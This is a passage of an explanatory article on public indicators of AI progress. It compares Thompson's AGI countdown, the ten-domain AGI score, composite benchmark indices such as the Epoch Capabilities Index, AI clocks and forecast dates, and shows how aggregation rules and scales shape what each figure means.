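# Public summary indicators of AI progress and how to interpret them

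## What public indicators of AI progress are

A public indicator of AI progress is a single figure, date or dial published to tell a general audience how far artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced. Research institutes, business schools, forecasting websites and individual commentators publish them. One looks like a progress bar filling towards 100%, another like a clock face close to midnight. Each summarizes a body of test results, news or expert opinion that few readers will look at. The purpose is to give legislators and newspaper readers one number they can take in, but they will miss whatever that number leaves out.

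### Basic terms

Much of the evidence of AI progress comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI models. For example, FrontierMath is a collection of hard mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty, and ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in small game-like environments whose rules it has to work out for itself.

A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test, and changing the harness can change the score a great deal. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, obtained the figure with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The same model scored 62.7% on the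 same day with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the like-for-like comparison (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly data survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses the word in this sense and warns that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" both of the benchmarks above, with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3 is saturated on only one of the two harnesses, since more than a third of the scale was still unused on the other.

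A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. The group changes with every release, and its members have similar scores. Stanford HAI found that in March 2026 the best models from four companies scored between 1,481 and 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard, which rates models by human votes. Indicators usually track the frontier, so the model a reader uses at work may be less capable than the published figure suggests.

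Frontier models can also outperform people at some tasks while failing at others that people find easy, a pattern researchers call jagged capability. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got the time right in 50.1% of cases, compared with 90.1% for humans. An average of two such results would not accurately describe performance on either task.

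Several indicators measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in rough terms means a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Publishers disagree about how capable, about which person, and about whether the system needs a body:

- Alan Thompson's *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a web page by an AI consultant, defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of the median human, and adds that it must be able to act on the physical world. Its milestones include making coffee in a strange kitchen. The same page also has a short version of the definition, in which the machine matches or beats a human "in every aspect". That is a much higher bar.
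- IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, from a Swiss business school, concerns "uncontrolled AGI": a system that excels at cognitive tasks, operates without supervision across many environments and can carry out physical actions.
- In a 2017 catalogue of AI research problems, Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, attached the label "agi" to anything that most capable humans can do. They kept a separate label, "super", for what only the very best people or human organisations can do.

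Small changes in the wording of a survey question can move forecasts by decades. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), a personal newsletter, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date respondents gave was 2047 for machines being able to do all tasks, but 2116 for all occupations being fully automatable. The newsletter attributes the gap to the definition alone. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may therefore have been reacting to the phrasing as much as to any difference in meaning.

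### Four kinds of indicator

The first kind of indicator is a percentage of progress toward a goal. Its publisher has to define the goal and decide how much each achievement adds to the percentage.

A score on an open-ended scale has no upper limit. The main example here is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. This lets people compare models released so far apart that any single benchmark would have saturated in between. A time horizon is also this kind of score. It is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

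Clocks are modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 to show how close humanity is to destroying itself. In September 2026 it stood at 85 seconds to midnight, its closest ever, according to The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026). AI is one of several dangers behind that setting, while IMD's clock covers only AI.

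The fourth kind of indicator is a forecast date, the day or year by which a group of forecasters expects some milestone. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, runs the best-known such questions about AGI.

| Kind | Indicator | Reading | Date of reading | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the way to a goal | Conservative countdown to AGI | 99% | September 2026 | Thompson |
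| Score on an open-ended scale | Epoch Capabilities Index | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Clock | AI Safety Clock | 18 minutes to midnight | 16 March 2026 | IMD |
| Forecast date | Arrival of the "first general AI system" | October 2032 | 26 July 2026 | Metaculus |

The ECI value comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, and the forecast comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions. Metaculus also has an easier question, on "weakly general AI", for which the July list showed August 2028. *Futures of Intelligence* gives the February forecasts as February 2028 for the easier milestone and July 2033 for the harder one. If it copied those dates correctly, the easier milestone moved six months later between February and July, while the harder one moved nine months earlier, so a newspaper could have reported either change as the news about AGI.

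### Level, speed and distance

People look to these figures for the current level of AI capability, the speed at which it is changing, or the distance left to some goal. Distance can mean either the share of items on a list that are still open or the number of years to go.

Thompson's countdown measures distance and provides little information on the other two questions. It stood at 96% in November 2025 and 99% in September 2026. Thompson will add the last point when a robot can do the kind of multi-step assembly that flat-pack furniture requires. In November 2026, he logged a new Google DeepMind robotics model that raised success at closing a toolbox lid from 0% to 93% and at folding trousers from 0% to 40%. The same month, he logged an Ant Group model for robotic touch that improved success rates by 14 to 25 points. Neither model demonstrated the required assembly, so the countdown stayed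 at 99% despite these gains.

The level of AI capability is just as hard to read from Thompson's percentage. Thompson counts an ability once it has been shown, and different machines may supply different abilities. One of the September entries at 99% concerns Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls Figure's humanoid robots. In homes it had never encountered, its success rate was 56% under all-or-nothing grading, which few people would guess from "99%". Even the remaining distance is given only as a count of abilities not yet shown, with no indication of whether the last one will take a month or five years.

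By contrast, two ECI readings a year apart give a usable idea of the speed of progress, but a single reading gives little idea of its level. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI itself calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number". To make it concrete, it fits a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score for a model with a given ECI. No point on the scale represents AGI, so the ECI can't show how far away AGI is.

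The clock is harder to classify because IMD sets its hand by weighing the sophistication of AI systems, their autonomy and their ability to act in the world together with the state of regulation. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre responsible, says that effective regulation could slow the clock or even reverse it. The hand could therefore move back in a year when AI systems improved. IMD adds that it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI. Alexandra Bell, who heads the *Bulletin*, said much the same of the Doomsday Clock at the prize ceremony covered by The Korea Times, explaining that it assesses present conditions and does not predict the future. Both publishers intend their clocks as judgements about danger today, although a hand moving towards midnight suggests that time is running out.

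A forecast date gives the distance to a milestone in years. It combines the forecasters' views about the current level of AI and the speed of progress, and a reader cannot separate them using the date alone.

### Why people began to make them

In 2017 two groups set out to measure AI progress because they could not find the information they needed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, launched its project first, in June. In its launch statement, EFF asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was, and complained that there was no good single place to look up the best results on well-specified tests. EFF was mainly interested in policy, and wanted to know which types of AI it had to start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety issues. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, a notice on the technology news site Slashdot,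 Eckersley described the work as a pilot and asked machine learning researchers to contribute.

Eckersley and Nasser organised their notebook in layers. A problem was an important category of task, such as reading comprehension. Each problem had metrics, usually test datasets, and each metric had the scores that particular systems had reached on particular dates, which the notebook plotted as charts. For generality, they proposed the metric "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", and marked it unsolved. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which judges converse with computer programs, changed its questions each year, so its scores were not stable over time, a difficulty common to long-running indicators. They suggested also putting each year's questions to the best entrants from earlier years.

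EFF now keeps the project's page as an archive, with a notice that it has not been updated since 2017. The first AI Index, which Stanford launched on 30 November 2017, may have used some of the project's work, since Stanford News (2017) lists EFF among the index's data suppliers.

The AI Index had a similar motive. Gray (2017), writing for the World Economic Forum, quotes its opening statement that without relevant data people were "flying blind" in their conversations and decisions about AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separates the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from technical performance, and adds expert comments to provide interpretation that the data lacked. Its one composite figure, the exploratory AI Vibrancy Index, combines trends in academia and industry to show how lively the field was, rather than what AI systems could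 do.

The project's ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026 with nine chapters and close to 400 pages. The vibrancy measure is now an online tool that compares 36 countries. The editors complained in 2017 that they lacked data, whereas the current editors have a great deal of it but find it increasingly difficult to rely on, because benchmarks are saturating, leading developers disclose less, and independent tests do not always confirm what developers report.

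Neither project reduced AI capability to one number, but later ones did. Epoch AI wanted a scale that would outlast individual benchmarks. IMD says it takes its clock to the mainstream media to reach people beyond academic and business circles.

### A test for indicators

Each indicator in the following sections is judged by whether someone who sees only the figure ends up with more accurate beliefs about level, speed or distance than they had before. The test considers only the figure because headlines and shared images seldom include the method. A rough number can pass if the audience started out further from the truth, and even an exact one can fail.

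Readers can misunderstand a summary indicator if they don't know its scale. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The same chapter lists a score of about 76.3% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Both numbers can be right because the first is a percentage of the human baseline, so 100% means matching the human reference score and 105% means exceeding it by 5%. The best models had almost caught up with people on this benchmark, but someone who saw only the first figure would probably conclude that AI solved nearly every problem, including the quarter or so that GPT-5.1 still failed.

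## Percentages of the way to AGI

AGI has no natural unit, so anyone who publishes a percentage of the way there has to decide what 100% means, which components to count, how much weight to give each one and how to add them up. These decisions can move the result by tens of points. In October 2025, Alan Thompson's countdown stood at 95%, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) put OpenAI's GPT-5 at 58%.

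Some forecasters avoid estimating how much of the way to AGI has been covered. In a 2021 report on when AGI might arrive, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy counted "what percentage of the way are we" among the difficult questions that depend heavily on judgement. The report started instead from the amount of research effort and computing power since 1956, and from the fact that nobody had yet built AGI.

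### Thompson's countdown

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is a log of AI news in which many entries include a percentage. The table gives six readings and the average pace between them.

| Date | Reading | An entry at that reading | Points a month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | – |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 0.6 |
| June 2024 | 75% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 1.8 |
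| July 2025 | 94% | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 1.5 |
| January 2026 | 97% | Plan to put Google's AI into the Atlas robot | 0.5 |
| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5 (Figure) | 0.25 |

Thompson decides how many points each announcement deserves and gives no formula or list of weights. The page does have a checklist of things a median human can do, such as working as a product manager or speaking two languages, and it places three milestones at approximate points on the scale. He gave eight points to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm, and six to GPT-4. He added the point that took the count to 97% because Google and Boston Dynamics said they aimed to combine their systems, though they had not yet demonstrated this.

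The goal is to match a median human, but Thompson has also added points for expert-level results. In December 2023 he raised the count from 56% to 61% when Google's Gemini Ultra passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. In his note on that entry, he gives scores of 34.5% for average humans and 89.8% for experts. GPT-4 had already scored 86.4%, so AI was far above the median human on this exam before the count rose. Thompson also cited Gemini Ultra's ability to handle images, audio and video, so some of the five points may be for that, but he doesn't give a breakdown.

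The milestones have also moved. Thompson placed a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak at around 80%. To pass, a machine has to walk into a strange house, find what it needs and make a cup of coffee. In September 2024, with the count at 76%, Thompson logged videos of the humanoid robot NEO and wrote that it had done this. But his checklist marks coffee-making as failed for both 2024 and 2025, and he declared the test fulfilled only in September 2026, at 99%. He credited Helix 2.5, whose demonstrations included tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, but not making coffee.

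Truthfulness rose even further, from around 50% to 99% in October 2026, when Thompson marked it as achieved after a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon could not answer a question correctly, it made something up 15% of the time and otherwise admitted that it did not know. Thompson judged this at least as good as the median human, citing research that people tell one or two lies a day. But lying deliberately is different from being confidently wrong, so the comparison doesn't establish much.

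By Thompson's own checklist, robots that could make coffee in any kitchen and chatbots that didn't invent facts did not exist until 2026. Someone who saw 88% in December 2024 and looked up the milestones would have concluded that both already existed.

The count has never gone down. Thompson openly marks only one entry as amended, the May 2024 entry for GPT-4o, in which he calls the model a "minor update" and raises the count from 73% to 74%. The original wording is gone, but the amendment cites a vision benchmark and new functions in the model's favour, which suggests that he first did not raise the count for the model and later added a point. Every entry that appears in both the March 2025 and November 2026 versions of *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* has the same figure in each.

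### The ten-domain score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based the components of their AGI score on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones. Psychologists derived the theory by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together across large numbers of people. The AGI score has ten domains worth ten points each, and each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. In hearing, for example, speech recognition is worth four points and a sense of rhythm is worth one.

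| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematical ability | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
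| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **58** |

The totals don't show where the models gained and lost points. In retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas and words fluently, and none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. Speed consists of ten one-point tests, of which both models passed only reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, one of them on a card-sorting task that requires working out an unstated rule from feedback.

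GPT-5's score appears as both 57% and 58%, sometimes within the same document. The difference comes from the working memory domain, where the summary table lists five points but the detailed table adds up to four.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can test a model on them by hand and issue their own estimate. This keeps the score from saturating as fixed benchmarks do, because graders can always use the best current tests, but two graders may disagree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of competing definitions of AGI, finds that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

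A score calculated by hand also goes out of date unless somebody repeats the work. In August 2026 the project's website, also titled *A Definition of AGI*, still gave only the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores. A November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still takes its data on frontier AI from the 2025 table. Anyone who quotes 57% today as the state of AI is describing a model several generations behind the latest.

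### Rules for adding the components

Hendrycks and colleagues add the ten domain scores, which is equivalent to taking their arithmetic mean. A high score in one domain therefore offsets a low score in another, point for point. Reynolds (2025) objects to this in *From Checklists to Clusters*, giving the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on long-term memory storage. The system gets nine points for speed even though it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

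Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system could reach 90% despite a kind of amnesia, with no long-term memory storage. They therefore recommend publishing the ten-domain profile along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is an argument for a different rule for calculating the total.

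Two stricter rules are the geometric mean and the minimum. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. The minimum is the score of the weakest domain. The next table applies all three rules to GPT-5's profile and changes only the score for long-term memory storage.

| Long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
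|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (as scored) | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 59% | 50% | 10% |
| 30% | 61% | 55% | 30% |
| 100% | 68% | 62% | 30% |

The first small improvement in memory adds one point to the arithmetic mean and fifty to the geometric mean. The minimum stops rising at 30% because speed then becomes the weakest domain. The geometric mean and the minimum are not much use for tracking progress, since both give GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero even though GPT-5 did better in seven of the ten domains. They are more useful as a warning that something essential is missing.

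Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, looks for a compromise in a family of averages that contains all of these rules:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, at p = −1. As p falls toward −∞, the result approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

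The weak point is the treatment of zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny floor value and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. That figure corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, it would be 39%. No test can show whether GPT-5's memory storage is at 1% of the human level or at a millionth of it. The 24% figure depends on the same choice of floor.

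Fourati supports his measure by noting that its 24% for GPT-5 is close to the model's 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that its 7% for GPT-4 is close to that model's 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because the two comparisons use different benchmarks and a percentage of puzzles solved has no fixed relation to a percentage of the way to AGI.

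Strict rules are also very sensitive to how the publisher divides the list. The standard CHC list, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reproduces it, includes long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains. If they had kept it as one domain and scored GPT-5 at the average of the two halves, 20%, no domain would have scored zero. The arithmetic mean of the nine domains would rise four points to 62%, while the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 55%.

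### Thompson's objections

Thompson added a critique of the ten-domain score to *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* within days of the score's publication. He first argues that AGI has always meant the level of the median human, and that Hendrycks and colleagues have raised the standard to that of an expert. They concede that 100% describes someone "highly proficient" across all the domains, which is more than a college degree implies.

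But the higher standard barely lowers GPT-5's score. An educated adult differs most from a median one in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points in those domains, so an easier standard there could add at most one. The model loses most of its points on things that ordinary people do every day, such as remembering what someone told them yesterday.

The second objection concerns the psychological theory, CHC, which Thompson calls highly controversial. Thompson quotes Kevin McGrew, a leading proponent of CHC and a co-author of the ten-domain score, who regards general intelligence as a statistical artefact. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow CHC, and direct readers to the published criticism.

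Thompson also calls the definition "post-hoc", which seems wrong for the domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the score because psychologists fixed the structure in advance, so nobody can quietly drop a domain in which an AI system does badly. The same review treats the weights and the adaptation of the tests as later choices made for AI, and Thompson has a better case about those.

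McGrew's view of general intelligence weakens the case for the total score more than for the ten domain scores, because it is hard to say what the total measures if no common ability lies behind the domains. An average still works tolerably well for people because, as Fourati notes, those who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. But GPT-5's domain scores range from 0% to 100%, so its average is a poor guide to its score in any one domain.

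Physical ability is the third point of dispute. Thompson holds that an intelligence that cannot act on the physical world is not general, and points out that the major IQ tests for children include handling blocks and other objects. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not motors and sensors. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that could do almost all human work, including physical work.

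This disagreement is partly about a word, but it can change the percentage a lot. The fuller form of CHC has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*. If all sixteen counted equally and GPT-5 scored zero on those six, its score would fall from 58% to 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which proposes a framework for interpreting AI performance, makes sensory and motor ability half of its generality score. With that weighting and a zero for sensory and motor ability, GPT-5 would score 29%.

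Thompson's last objection is that one author is a long-time critic of AI, which he thinks biased the result. The tasks are public, so someone who suspects bias can grade a model again and compare the results.

### Equal steps and the last per cent

In 2023, several readers of Thompson's countdown projected when it would reach 100%. Dennis Xiloj used GPT-4 to do this twice. The June projection gave 18 July 2025, and the December one, made when the page listed more milestones, gave 26 January 2025. Another reader fitted a curve to the readings in July and got October 2026. A third projection, made in October, gave July 2026.

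All four projected dates have passed. On the earliest, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* stood at 88%. The October 2026 projection came closest, with the countdown at 99%. But Thompson decides when to award a point, so the projection's closeness is weak evidence that the reader had understood the pace of AI.

The table of readings shows the same problem. From March 2023 to June 2024 the count rose by 1.8 points a month, a pace that would have brought it to 100% in about August 2025. It has since slowed to a quarter of a point a month. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no such slowdown. The slowdown is in how quickly Thompson awards the few points he has left. Someone following only the countdown could conclude that AI progress had nearly stopped, or that AGI was weeks away.

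It is also unclear what the last point is for. In October 2026 Thompson wrote that it rested on a single demonstration of furniture assembly. That same month he called learning without forgetting one of the last missing pieces, and in November he described sensing temperature and texture as still open. His checklist has no tick for taste in any year, but it does tick furniture assembly for 2026, even though he is withholding the last point for that ability. The countdown could therefore reach 100% after one good demonstration or stay at 99% for years.

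The ten-domain score has fixed weights, but its points also take unequal effort to gain. GPT-5 scored 31 points more than GPT-4, released about two and a half years earlier. A straight line through the two scores reaches 100% in late 2028. However, 23 of the 42 points GPT-5 lacks are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it did no better than GPT-4. Extending the line therefore means assuming steady progress in domains that had shown none. Hendrycks and colleagues gave no date for reaching 100%, saying only that it was unlikely within a year because of obstacles such as hallucination and continual learning.

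AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, a follow-up article by members of the project, sorts the missing points by the kind of work each would take. Some need only ordinary engineering. Others need a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a shift as large as the move to pretrained Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models). A point for musical judgement and a point for lasting memory count the same in the total, but one may take years more research than the other. Labelling each missing point this way would be more useful than the percentage to a reader who wants to know how much time is left.

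## Combining many tests into one index

An index built from test scores puts AI models on a common scale without requiring a definition of AGI. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, averages the scores using weights it chooses itself. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate each test's difficulty and each AI model's capability from the scores.

### Averaging with chosen weights

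Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in use in November 2026, has nine tests in four categories. Each category is worth 25%.

| Category | Test | What the AI model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce files for long business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across several apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
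| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Complete scientific tasks at a command line | 15% |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve problems whose answer is a number, formula or function | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 questions without making things up | 15% |
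| | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Sebastian Raschka's online gallery of language models lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The mean of these scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell that the model scored about three times as high in knowledge work as in science. Even the category scores don't establish that it is worse at science, because the science tests may be harder.

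A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models' scores on it vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading models score between 20% and 60% on FrontierCode and between 70% and 74% on HLE-Diamond. The gap on FrontierCode would be worth 6 points of the index, and the gap on HLE-Diamond 0.4 points. FrontierCode would have fifteen times the influence on the ranking, although its official weight is one and a half times as large.

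The index also rewards more than ability. Five of its 100 points are for a low rate of invented answers on Omniscience, so a model that declined every question would earn all five. AutomationBench gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a guardrail, which is a condition that held at the start and should still hold at the end.

Briefcase results have to be converted to a percentage before they can enter the index. Other AI models judge the submissions, partly by comparing them in pairs, and Artificial Analysis converts their judgments into an Elo rating, the type of rating used in chess. It then subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 100%. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%, and another 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, and says it may change the conversion as models improve.

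An average like this works only if every model has a score on every test. Chatbots from 2023 would probably score close to zero on most of these nine tests, so the index would be useless for comparing them with each other. Replacing the tests makes old and new index scores incomparable, since a new version of the index can lower the scores of models that have not changed.

### Estimating difficulty from the scores

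Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They start from a formula for the score that a given AI model should get on a given benchmark:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

- C is the capability of the AI model. After rescaling, this is the model's ECI.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark, on the same scale as C.
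- α is the slope of the benchmark, which determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant e is about 2.718.

When capability equals difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. The formula comes from item response theory, which test designers use to compare students who sat different exams.

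The following example uses invented numbers to show how a combined index can compare two models that never took the same test. The example has two tests, each with a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not taken | 100 |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% | 120 |
| New model | not taken | 50% | 140 |

We set the old model at 100. It scored 50% on the easy test, so that test's difficulty is also 100. The middle model scored 88% on the easy test, and σ(2) is 0.88, so 0.1 × (C − 100) must equal 2 and the middle model is at 120. It scored 12% on the hard test, which corresponds to σ(−2), so that test's difficulty is 20 points above the middle model, at 140. The new model scored 50% on the hard test, so it is also at 140, 40 points above the old model.

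The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 98% for the new model on the easy test and 2% for the old model on the hard one. Neither test alone would have measured the distance between the two models well.

In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and the scores never fit together exactly. Ho and colleagues therefore used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit 1,324 real scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score.

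The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. That page also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and that members of its safety team co-wrote it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

Epoch AI has since replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian version, described in its *Methodology*. The new version produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The ECI is the mean of those values, published with a 90% interval. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, because scores close to 0% or 100% are compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

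Epoch AI doesn't set weights by hand, but its choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its influence without adding information. They also think their set of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Artificial Analysis, which uses a weighted average, at least publishes its weights in a table.

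### The zero, the unit and the shifting scores

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding 50 to every C and every D leaves all the expected scores the same. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves them the same. The scores therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a point is, and whoever builds the index has to choose both.

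Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, and set that benchmark's slope to 1. On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, and GPT-5 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two scales differ roughly as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, in where zero falls and how large a unit is. The 0.84 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in the paper correspond to 20 ECI points, so GPT-4 converts to 125. Epoch AI's own tables put it at about 126.

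Ratios between ECI scores aren't meaningful because they depend on the scale. GPT-5's score is 19% higher than GPT-4's on the public scale and 66% higher on the paper's scale. Ratios between score gaps are the same on both scales, so one improvement can be called twice as large as another.

Existing index scores can change when new results are added, because the computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Suppose another model joins the invented example and scores 88% on the easy test but 27% on the hard one. Its results alone would put the hard test's difficulty at 130 instead of 140, so the combined estimate falls somewhere in between. This lowers the estimated capability of the original new model, which took only the hard test, even though its score on that test is still 50%.

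In the real index, the shifts have been small. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.3 in the edition that Epoch AI used to study the acceleration of AI progress, and 142.7 in the edition behind its page on the frontier trend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 in the first and 153.1 in the second. Some of this may come from the change of fitting procedure rather than from new data. One Epoch AI table gives GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, but under the current procedure GPT-5 and the other anchor model have no interval. Anyone quoting a change over time should take both values from the same edition.

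### The record since GPT-4

Most of the values below come from the Epoch AI trend page. The last is from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
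| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 167 | – |

GPT-4 is at 125.8 in the edition that has o1 at 142.3. Either way, the frontier rose by about 41 points in three and a half years, mostly after mid-2024. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024 fits the later rows.

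The timing of the change is less clear. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and says only that the two roughly coincide. Ho and colleagues found the same break in an earlier version of the data, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. When they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need a closer look. The table supports a faster pace since 2024, but the exact month is unreliable.

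A ten-point gap on the index corresponds to a larger difference in test results on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the original ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

| Benchmark | Slope | Expected score at ECI 140 | Expected score at ECI 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 59% |
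| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 72% |

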